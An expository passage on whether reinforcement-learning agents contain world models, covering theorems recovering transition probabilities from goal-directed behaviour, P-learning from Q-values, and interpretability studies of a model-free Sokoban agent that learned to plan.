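The observer raises $k$ from 0 and notes where the agent first prefers "at most $k$". The best agent changes its choice at 7, and dividing by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7. This is partly luck, since the agent would change at the same point for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. More tries would narrow the range. (For nearly perfect agents, the paper also uses a version that subtracts one half from the changeover point before dividing, which would give 0.65 here.)

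The weaker agent's regret bound lets it accept a chance of 0.35 when 0.65 is available, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. It may change its choice at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Changing earlier or later would break the bound, so even a mediocre agent's choices reveal roughly what the probability is.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The observer needs to see only the agent's first action each time, so the agent never has to carry out the rest of the goal. The proof also requires competence at far fewer goals than the theorem assumes, only one such goal for each transition and value of $k$.

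### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

The bound isn't useful when $n=1$, so Richens and colleagues separately considered an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, meaning that each of its goals must come true right after its first action. Their Theorem 2 shows that even if the agent is optimal at all such goals, knowing its policy doesn't narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

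Suppose two rooms each have a lamp and two buttons. In one room, each button lights the lamp 20% of the time, and in the other, each lights it 90% of the time. If an agent has to light the lamp immediately, it can press either button in both rooms, so the same policy is optimal in both and we can't tell from it which room the agent is in. If one button were better than the other, we could tell which from the agent's choice, but not how well either works. A longer goal lets the agent use its first action to bet on what will happen later, which it can't do when that action has to light the lamp.

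The theorem shows that short-sighted agents can succeed without a model, so their success is no evidence that they have one, though the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### An experiment with an agent that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. To recover a model, they used simpler goals than those in the proof, such as "ten successes in a row, or three failures in a row". If an action succeeds with probability 0.7, the ten successes have a chance of 0.028 and the three failures 0.027, so the best agent narrowly prefers the successes. If the goal required only two failures, which have a chance of 0.09, the agent would prefer the failures. The switch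 in preference between two and three failures gives an estimate of about 0.72 for the action's probability of success.

At every amount of experience and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average. With more training, the agents could handle deeper goals, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. Here $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agents' average shortfall stayed within 4%. Some of the average errors were:

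| Goal depth used to question the agent | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Questioning the same agents with goals deeper than about 50 barely improved the estimates, while giving the agents more experience improved them a lot. This is probably because the researchers built each agent to estimate the transition probabilities from its experience and then plan with those estimates. The recovery procedure used only the agent's choices, but the agent was already using a model to make them. The error in an estimated frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so twenty times as much experience should reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. At depth 600, the measured error fell by a factor of five.

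The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, even when the agent is far from perfect. It doesn't show that a model emerges in an agent built without one. To test that, the researchers would have had to query an agent trained by a model-free method.

The experiment does illustrate another use of the procedure. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent behaves almost optimally according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same questions recover that model, including its mistakes. Older theorems that infer beliefs from choices, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, require an agent to rank all its options consistently. This result requires less of the agent's behavior, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

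### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic and that the agent fully observes its environment, which rules out many practical agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that chooses at random can hedge by aiming for each alternative some of the time. The observer now looks for the value of $k$ at which "at most $k$" becomes the agent's more likely choice. With $m$ tries, the error is at most

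$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to 0.189 at depth 51 and 0.032 at depth 1,001, compared with 0.105 and 0.024 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin for every opening bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

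Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The alternatives in the original proof are long lists of sequences. With ten tries, "at most six successes" covers 848 sequences of success and failure. The new proof compares two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, much as in the experiment. For an agent that doesn't randomise and has a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

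Under partial observability, the bound for random policies still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof need very little intelligent movement. The goal has no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually enter state $s$ and take action $a$ as many times as necessary. The agent only has to reason at the start, when it decides which alternative is more likely.

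This caveat applies to the original theorem as well. The proof uses only the agent's ability to bet on how often an action will have a certain result, not the ability to navigate and carry out long tasks that "good at many goals" suggests. To bet well for every value of $k$, an agent must in effect know the probability, so the assumption is already close to the conclusion. A delivery robot might reliably reach every room in a building and still be bad at guessing whether a certain door will stick more than six times in ten. That robot would violate the regret bound, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

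It is also hard to see how an agent could have learned the probabilities in an environment where all states look alike, unless it had information besides its observations, such as a reward for success. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about the agent's observations instead of the true states, an optimal agent in such an environment wouldn't need to know the probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were rewarded for finishing quickly.

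Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead recovers a predictor of the agent's observations. It assumes that the environment can restart after each episode, so an observer can recreate the same history and question the agent about it repeatedly. Any agent that is optimal at a rich enough class of goals must then implicitly encode a model of how its observations develop. The observer can also accept different histories that lead to roughly the same belief about the hidden state, which adds only a small error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

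### New goals and changed environments

All these theorems concern new goals in an unchanging environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), published a year before the paper on general agents, concerns changes in the environment itself. It proves that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which also describes what causes what.

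Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. For example, suppose a switch makes a lamp light up and a bell ring in the same step. Either the lamp's circuit triggers the bell or the bell's circuit triggers the lamp. Both arrangements have the same transition probabilities, so an agent can pursue any goal involving the lamp and the bell without knowing which is right. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the bell will still ring only if its circuit triggers the lamp. An agent that has to cope with this change straight away needs to know which circuit triggers the other.

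### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

On a conference poster for *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from Theorem 1: "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They recommend that researchers focus on learning good world models.

Some researchers prefer model-free methods because an accurate model of a complicated environment is very hard to learn. The theorem implies that an agent that meets the regret bound can't avoid this difficulty, because its policy must contain the same information as the model. Training such an agent is therefore at least as hard as learning the transition probabilities. The poster also lists a second drawback of model-based methods, the large amount of computation needed to make decisions with a model. The theorem has no bearing on that, because an agent could learn about its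 environment during training and then act without planning, as Dreamer's policy does.

The theorem also does not imply that model-free training must fail. It applies to the finished policy, however the agent learned it. If a model-free method produced an agent that met the regret bound, the method would have succeeded, and the theorem would show that the agent's policy determined a model. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks could produce implicit world models in this way. A fair version of their slogan is that no general agent can be ignorant of its environment, which leaves open how to train one.

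Even "know" may be too strong because, as the authors concede, they haven't shown that the agent uses the model. An environment the size of the one in their experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 tries, the procedure needs at most 25 answers about each, or 50,000 in all. An agent could in principle have memorised those answers one by one. Storing 2,000 probabilities and computing the answers from them would take far less memory, so a network with limited capacity might well learn to do that. But that argument depends on how networks learn, which the proof doesn't address. Wentworth's theorem does penalise storage, which is how it reaches a conclusion about what is inside the agent.

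The assumptions about the environment also exclude many settings in which researchers train agents. In chess, pawns can't move backwards, so most positions can't recur during a game, and an agent could return to one only if a new game counted as part of the same environment. In the ring of rooms, closing the door changes a transition probability, which the theorem doesn't allow. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be even tighter in more realistic environments, but they haven't proved it.

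The paper also suggests that the procedure could make capable agents safer. If an agent understands an environment better than its supervisors do, the supervisors could extract its model and use it to check the agent's plans. The model would become more accurate as the agent became better at long tasks, which is when supervisors would need it most. The paper extracts models only from agents in the small random environment, and leaves a version that works at larger scales to future work.

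The theorem's greatest restriction is that it applies only to agents with many goals. MuZero learns to win one game at a time, so a value-equivalent model can serve it well even if some of the model's transitions are false. In the earlier example of a model of the ring that mistakes B for E, only a different goal, such as going from A to B in one move, would expose the error. Richens and colleagues set out to test the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model. Brooks based that view on robots with a few fixed behaviours, and the theorem doesn't contradict him about those. Most model-free agents likewise learn from a single reward function, so their choices alone may reveal little about the environment. But many also store a value for each action, and these values contain more information than the choices.

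## What a Q-learner's values reveal about its environment

In the earlier example of two rooms, each with a lamp and two buttons, the same policy was optimal in both, so an agent's choices couldn't show which room it was in. Its Q-values would show this, because if lighting the lamp brings a reward of 1, each button is worth 0.2 in one room and 0.9 in the other. Q-learning never estimates transition probabilities, but the Q-values it stores depend on them in a simple way.

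If the reward depends on the state the agent reaches, the Bellman equation is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

The value $V(s')$ comes from the Q-values. If the agent always takes its best action, $V(s')$ is the highest Q-value in $s'$. An observer who knows the Q-values, policy, rewards and discount factor can therefore work out every term in the brackets. Only the probabilities are unknown, and the equation is linear in them.

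Suppose an action leads to one of two states, worth 1 and 0, with no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9. If $p$ is the probability of reaching the better state, then $Q = 0.9p$, so a Q-value of 0.63 means that $p$ is 0.7. If both states are worth 1, the Q-value is 0.9 for every $p$, so $p$ can't be inferred from it.

### How many goals it takes

With three possible next states, one Q-value no longer determines the probabilities. If states X, Y and Z are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, a Q-value of 0.585 means that $p_X + 0.5\,p_Y = 0.65$, which fits probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but also 0.65, 0 and 0.35. Suppose the agent has also learned Q-values for a second goal, under which Y is worth 1 and the others nothing. A Q-value of 0.27 for that goal gives $p_Y = 0.3$, and the other two probabilities follow. The second goal has to be independent of the first, because one that made the three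 states worth 2, 1 and 0 would only double the first equation.

With $N$ possible next states, there are $N-1$ unknown probabilities, because all $N$ must add up to 1. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) proves that $N-1$ goals are enough if the observer knows which states are possible. If the observer knows only that there are at most $N$, it takes $2N-1$ goals, because two candidate distributions may cover entirely different sets of states. If any state might follow any other, the main theorem requires as many goals as there are states. These results hold for almost every choice of reward functions, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous range work with probability 1.

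In a deterministic environment each action has one result, so $N$ is 1 and a single goal is enough. The ring of rooms is one of the rare exceptions. Its only reward is at the goal, and rooms B and E are both one move away, so the Q-value of 0.9 for moving from A to B would be the same if the move led to E. (A value-equivalent model can confuse the two rooms for the same reason.) A tiny change to the rewards removes the ambiguity. If entering B costs 0.01, the bracketed term in the equation is different for every room:

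| Room entered | Start | A | B | C | D | E | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward plus discounted value | 0.7209 | 0.801 | 0.89 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The Q-value of each move now matches exactly one room. The Q-learner's twelve numbers, together with the rewards, determine where all twelve moves lead.

In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) had already rearranged the Bellman equation to recover a model from a single value function. According to Letcher and colleagues, that method works only in deterministic environments and requires distant states to have clearly different values, which is rare in practice.

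Learning Q-values for more policies or discount factors can't always replace learning them for more reward functions. Suppose an action leads to one of three dead-end rooms, which give rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at every step. The action has the same Q-value if it always leads to the room with reward 1 as it does if it leads to each of the other two half the time. This holds for every policy and discount factor, so only Q-values for a different reward function can distinguish the two cases.

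### The successor representation

An agent can learn about every state at once by storing expected visits instead of values. Peter Dayan proposed this in 1993 as the successor representation, the table $M(s,s')$ of expected discounted visits that passed one of Tolman's tests and failed the other. Each column of the table is a set of values for one goal, being in state $s'$, and all the columns assume the same policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the table as a matrix formula, which an observer can turn round:

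$$M = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}, \qquad P_\pi = \frac{I - M^{-1}}{\gamma}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent behaves as usual. For example, suppose an agent in a hallway leaves with probability 0.7 at each step and never comes back. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted visits to the hallway, including the current one, are $1 + 0.27 + 0.27^2 + \dots \approx 1.37$. From that figure, an observer can calculate that the chance of staying is $(1 - 1/1.37)/0.9$, or 0.3. The table averages over the agent's actions, so it doesn't show which one leads out of the hallway. To recover the full transition function, an observer would need a separate row for each action.

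The agent can adapt to new rewards at once because the table stores predictions of what will happen separately from rewards. Murphy notes that this suits agents with intrinsic rewards, which often change as the agent gains information. But the new values are still for the old policy. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that new rewards usually change the best policy too, and the table can't directly supply the new policy. An agent that has always avoided a corridor expects almost no visits to the rooms beyond it, even after someone puts a reward there.

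If the transitions change, the table itself becomes wrong. If the hallway door jams, the correct figure rises from 1.37 to 10, and the agent has to relearn it from experience. *Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (2023) therefore suggests learning a world model and calculating the expected visits from it, which makes the agent model-based again.

People seem to adapt to changes somewhat better than a plain successor representation does. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which participants learned which states led to which rewards. The experimenters then changed the rewards for half of them and the transitions for the other half. Participants adapted significantly better to new rewards, but they also adapted partly to new transitions, which the standard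 algorithm can't do. A probabilistic version reproduced this partial success without replaying past experience.

### P-learning

Few agents store a table of expected visits, but many learn Q-values for several goals. To recover a model from these, Letcher and colleagues reverse Q-learning. Both methods use the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Q-learning takes the transitions from the environment and adjusts the values to close the gap, while their method, P-learning, keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the transitions. In a deterministic environment, the model is a function $f$ that predicts the next state, and the gap for goal $g$ is

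$$r_g(f(s,a)) + \gamma V_g(f(s,a)) - Q_g(s,a)$$

P-learning picks a state, an action and a goal, and uses the model to predict the next state. It computes a value from that state's reward and value, then changes the model to shrink the gap between this and the agent's Q-value. It takes no further steps in the environment. In the two-state example, if each update adds 0.9 times the gap, an initial guess of 0.5 for $p$ moves to 0.662, then 0.693, then 0.699. If the goals don't determine the answer, the result depends on the initial guess. For example, $p$ would stay at 0.5 if the two states had equal value.

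Letcher and colleagues tried this on agents trained in FourRooms, MountainCar and Reacher with PQN, a recent form of Q-learning for neural networks. FourRooms is a grid of 68 cells in four connected rooms. In its windy version, the agent moves in the direction it chose only half the time, and in its teleporting version, four cells send it to a random place in the opposite room. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Reacher, the agent controls the turning force at each joint of a two-jointed arm. The researchers used value iteration to plan inside each extracted model for goals the agent had never trained on, then tested the resulting policies in the true environment.

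| Environment | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, deterministic | 1 | Exact model; optimal policies for new goals |
| FourRooms, windy | 4 | Policies within about 1% of optimal |
| FourRooms, teleporting | 20 | Policies within about 0.1% of optimal |
| MountainCar | 4 positions | Normalised model error of 0.0067 |
| Reacher | 4 fingertip positions | Normalised model error of 0.00012; nearly optimal policies |

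In the deterministic version, the researchers subtracted a different random amount between 0 and 1 from the reward for each cell, which distinguishes the cells just as the charge for entering room B does. In the teleporting version, the theorem for arbitrary environments calls for 68 goals, but 20 were enough for good planning. In the windy version, the researchers supplied the procedure with the fact that each move ends in the same cell or a neighbouring one. This left five possible outcomes for each move, so four goals were the right number.

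The Reacher result is the most surprising. The agent trained on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip near a point one unit away in a different direction. For goals of this type in a continuous space, the theory guarantees a unique model only if the goals cover the whole space, including the joints' speeds. The extracted model was very accurate anyway, and predicted the speeds as well as the angles. The researchers then used it to plan for three new goals: a point twice as far away, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint velocities. All three policies were nearly optimal, although no reward in training had depended directly on velocity.

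The values probably contain this information because two arms in the same position but moving at different speeds will bring the fingertip to a target at different times, so an accurate Q-function has to give them different values. Letcher and colleagues suggest more generally that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode the dynamics of every variable that those variables depend on, but they leave this hypothesis for future work.

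### How errors in the values affect the model

A trained network's Q-values are never exact, and their errors change the estimate of $p$ more when the next states are closer in value. In the two-state example, a Q-value of 0.60 instead of 0.63 changes the estimate from 0.7 to 0.667. If the states were worth 1 and 0.9, the correct Q-value would be 0.873, and the same error of 0.03 would lower the estimate to 0.367. The error in $p$ is the error in the Q-value divided by $0.9$ times the difference between the states' values.

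Letcher and colleagues prove a general version for random environments. Let $M$ now be the matrix of bracketed terms, with a row for each goal and a column for each next state. If the Q-values for any state and action are off by at most $\epsilon$ in total across the goals, and $M$ has enough independent rows, then

$$\lVert \hat{P} - P \rVert_1 \le \lVert M^{+} \rVert_1\,(1+\gamma m)\,\epsilon$$

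where $m$ is the number of actions and $M^{+}$ is the inverse of $M$, or its nearest equivalent if $M$ isn't square. The inverse is large when two states have almost the same value under every goal, and small errors in the Q-values then do the most damage.

In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the observer only has to pick the right next state, so the recovered model stays perfect until the errors in the Q-values pass a threshold. In the ring with the 0.01 charge, the two most similar rooms are the start and C, whose figures differ by 0.0081. Recovery is guaranteed if every Q-value is within about 0.002 of the truth. With larger errors, the observer might confuse the two rooms.

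These limits make the Reacher result even stranger, because the agent's Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57, several thousand times that of the model extracted from them. P-learning may depend more on the values being consistent with each other than on their being accurate. If the agent in the two-state example had learned half the correct value for everything, it would value the better state at 0.5 and the action at 0.315. The observer would still calculate that $p$ is 0.7, because an error that scales every value equally cancels out, which independent errors don't do.

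The researchers also trained Reacher agents with networks of 42 different sizes. The agents that earned more reward had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The better models may not have caused the higher reward, since a larger network may learn more accurate Q-values, which would improve both the reward and the model.

### Can the agent use this information?

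The Reacher result shows that the agent's values contain enough information for an outside procedure to plan for the velocity goal. Letcher and colleagues make a stronger claim when they describe the result as evidence of "hidden generalisation capabilities" in the agent. The agent's own policy had learned to respond only to fingertip goals. For the velocity goal, the researchers used P-learning to train a separate network as the model, supplied the new reward function, and planned with value iteration.

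When the ring has a penalty for entering B, an observer can work out the whole map from the Q-learner's twelve Q-values. But when the door to the goal closes, the Q-learner still walks back to it from the start, because its algorithm has no step that builds a map from those values or searches a map for another route. It has an implicit world model in the sense that someone can recover one from its values, but it doesn't plan with that model.

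The outside procedure was also given the reward functions and could query the Q-value of any action in any state. In Reacher and MountainCar, its model predicted the next state as the current state plus a learned change, which suits objects that move only a little at each step. This design can't explain the whole result, since a model that predicted no movement would be useless for planning, but some of the accuracy may come from it rather than from the agent.

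The same doubt applies to a second MountainCar experiment. The researchers trained one agent on positions and another on velocities, and found that the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this to mean that agents with different objectives can encode nearly identical models. The agents may have learned the same errors, but the extraction could also have introduced them, because it used the same kind of network and settings both times.

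P-learning is mainly useful for getting a model when an agent already exists and the environment is no longer available. Letcher, Richardson and Foerster say in an earlier draft that training a model from scratch is more efficient for anyone who can still collect experience. P-learning can't be used on agents that learn no Q-values, and the paper doesn't cover partial observability or what the Q-network computes on the way to its outputs. A network that predicts the next state in its middle layers and one that has only memorised good values could give the same Q-values, and P-learning would extract the same model from both.

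## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without a built-in model

To find out whether a network predicts future states, researchers have to look at what it computes as it chooses an action. They have done this most thoroughly for a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if nothing is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in a corner can't be moved, so the level becomes unsolvable if that corner has no target. A box in a corridor can also cut the player off from the other boxes. The standard research levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

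Sokoban tests planning because a push that looks good now can make the level impossible many moves later. Researchers test agents on new, computer-generated levels, so memorised solutions don't help. Solving Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that solves every level. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need memory to know where things are. If it uses its memory anyway, it is probably for something else, such as working on a plan.

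In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan in puzzles like Sokoban without being given a model or a planning algorithm. They called their network DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and a ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid. In the DRC agents that later researchers examined, the grid matches the board and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. The network updates each square's numbers based on that square and its neighbours, using the same rule everywhere on the board.

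The usual version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is a "tick". If $f$ is one run of the stack, $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board and $s_{t-1}$ is the memory left over from the previous move, the new memory is

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The network therefore has nine layers of computation for each move, and at the next move it can continue from where it stopped. A final part turns the memory into a probability for each move and an estimate of the state's value.

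Guez and colleagues trained DRC with a model-free policy-gradient method. The agent gets a reward for putting a box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Training does not reward the network for predicting the next board.

### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, to learn from relatively little data, and to do better when it has more time to think. They compared DRC with several other networks on test levels of ordinary difficulty:

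| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates futures with a model) | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (has a search tree built in) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

DRC also performed well on levels harder than those it trained on. When Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%, while I2A's developers had reported a 34% drop for their agent.

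To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while an LSTM without a grid didn't improve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, though performance declined slightly beyond 16. The wait seems to have prevented hasty pushes, because in the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

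The agent sometimes creates this time itself. Early in a level, it may walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the agent with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Most of the circling therefore seems to be a way of gaining time, though some may be accidental.

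These results are hard to explain if the agent has one fixed response to each board, but they don't establish that it plans. A network that applies a long series of rules of thumb, each building on the last, might also need several ticks to finish and do better with extra ticks.

### Reading the agent's intentions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC(3,3) agent. They counted it as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their first step was to train probes to read two features of each square on the board:

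- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each feature has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. These values depend on what the agent does later in the level, so they can't be read directly from the board. A probe that finds them has therefore found more than a representation of the present state.

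The probes were very simple. The smallest took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and had 160 adjustable weights, 32 for each of the five values. Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five values. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the agent never visits most squares. If "never" were right for 90% of squares, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of about 0.19.

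Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than probes that read the board. Including neighbouring squares in a probe's input barely helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The mistakes were mostly about how the agent would walk when it wasn't pushing a box, and later steps almost always corrected them. A similar probe by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

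### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues then followed the arrows from tick to tick. In one level, the agent at first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target. This would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the agent first planned to send two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the agent soon redirected the other box.

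The plan also adapted when the researchers added or removed walls partway through a level. This resembles closing the door in the ring of rooms, except that the Sokoban agent can see the new wall and doesn't have to discover it. It still has to work out a new route before taking it, which the Q-learner in the ring couldn't do.

These levels were hand-made examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the effect over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan matched its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in the circling agent. Its plans were unusually poor when it began a circle, then improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments in other episodes.

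The arrows tended to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, on several routes at once, so Bush and colleagues compared the process to parallel bidirectional search. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 7. The plan needs an arrow on each of squares 1 to 6. If the network can add one arrow per tick at each end, the two halves meet after three ticks, whereas building from the box alone would take six. In an open grid, searching from both ends also covers fewer squares, since 85 squares lie within six steps of a starting point but only 25 lie within three steps of each end, or 50 altogether. MuZero's tree search, by contrast, only works forwards from the current position. The Sokoban agent can work backwards because the targets are visible from the start.

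### Changing the plan

A probe might read a plan that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the agent did. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each value $k$, such as "left" or "never". To make the network represent a square as having that value, they added the weights to its activity $g$ at that square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then marked squares on the short route as "never" and added a single arrow pointing along the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights of a similar size.

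| Layer changed | Walking route, probe's weights | Walking route, random weights | Box route, probe's weights | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The single arrow matters most because the researchers indicated only the first step of the long route, and the agent supplied the rest. In the examples they show, the plan they decoded a few steps later followed the new route. An agent with a fixed response to each decoded arrow would have taken the first step and then had no reason to continue along that route.

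Taufeeque and colleagues made similar changes in difficult standard levels, with less clear results. Changing a box's planned direction changed the push as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, because the agent often avoided pushes that would trap a box. Changing the agent's planned walking direction had much less effect, even by the more generous count. Once the researchers stopped interfering, the agent usually found and followed a better plan.

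Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and tested how well probes could read each copy's plan and how many more levels it solved after waiting five steps. The two measures rose together. This correlation alone would be weak evidence that the two are connected, because many things improve as an agent learns, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, most of the benefit from waiting had appeared by 70 million steps out of two billion.

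### The mechanism in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of how the network builds its plan. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and labelled 59 "path channels". A high number for a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels hold moves for about the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and later push another down across the same square.

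To check these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%. Changing path channels directly also steered the agent better than using the earlier probes, which had picked up some channels that merely correlated with the plan.

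The network builds a route as follows:

1. The layers that read the picture place the first arrows next to boxes and targets.
2. Sets of weights called plan extension kernels copy an arrow to the next square in its direction. Some kernels work forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Weaker kernels start a turn, so the route normally goes straight until something stops it.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers in the path channels. The same kernels carry these numbers back along the route and erase it, until another branch can grow.
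4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each channel suppresses the others, and the stronger one wins.

The third step is a form of backtracking. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. The negative number at the wall erased the last stretch, and the route grew in another direction from an earlier junction. When the researchers made that number positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. When they repeated the test in 512 levels, the change stopped the erasure 85% of the time in the channels for later moves.

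The researchers found the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random starting points. In the first network, the suppression between competing routes was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. They also used their account to improve the agent. It had been failing on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide because the arrows faded with distance. Making the relevant weights 20% stronger let it solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide, but strengthening them further could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

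### Does it compare plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in the strict sense of generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. They found no values attached to individual plans, and the time the agent needed didn't match the work of a standard search algorithm. The later analysis found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, but the choice depends on something simpler than expected reward.

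An experiment showed this by giving the network two half-finished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route needed two more arrows to reach the target, the network chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the long route needed three more arrows and the short one needed two, it chose the short one. In ordinary play, the network chooses short routes because they are complete sooner, so it behaves as if it counted steps, although it doesn't.

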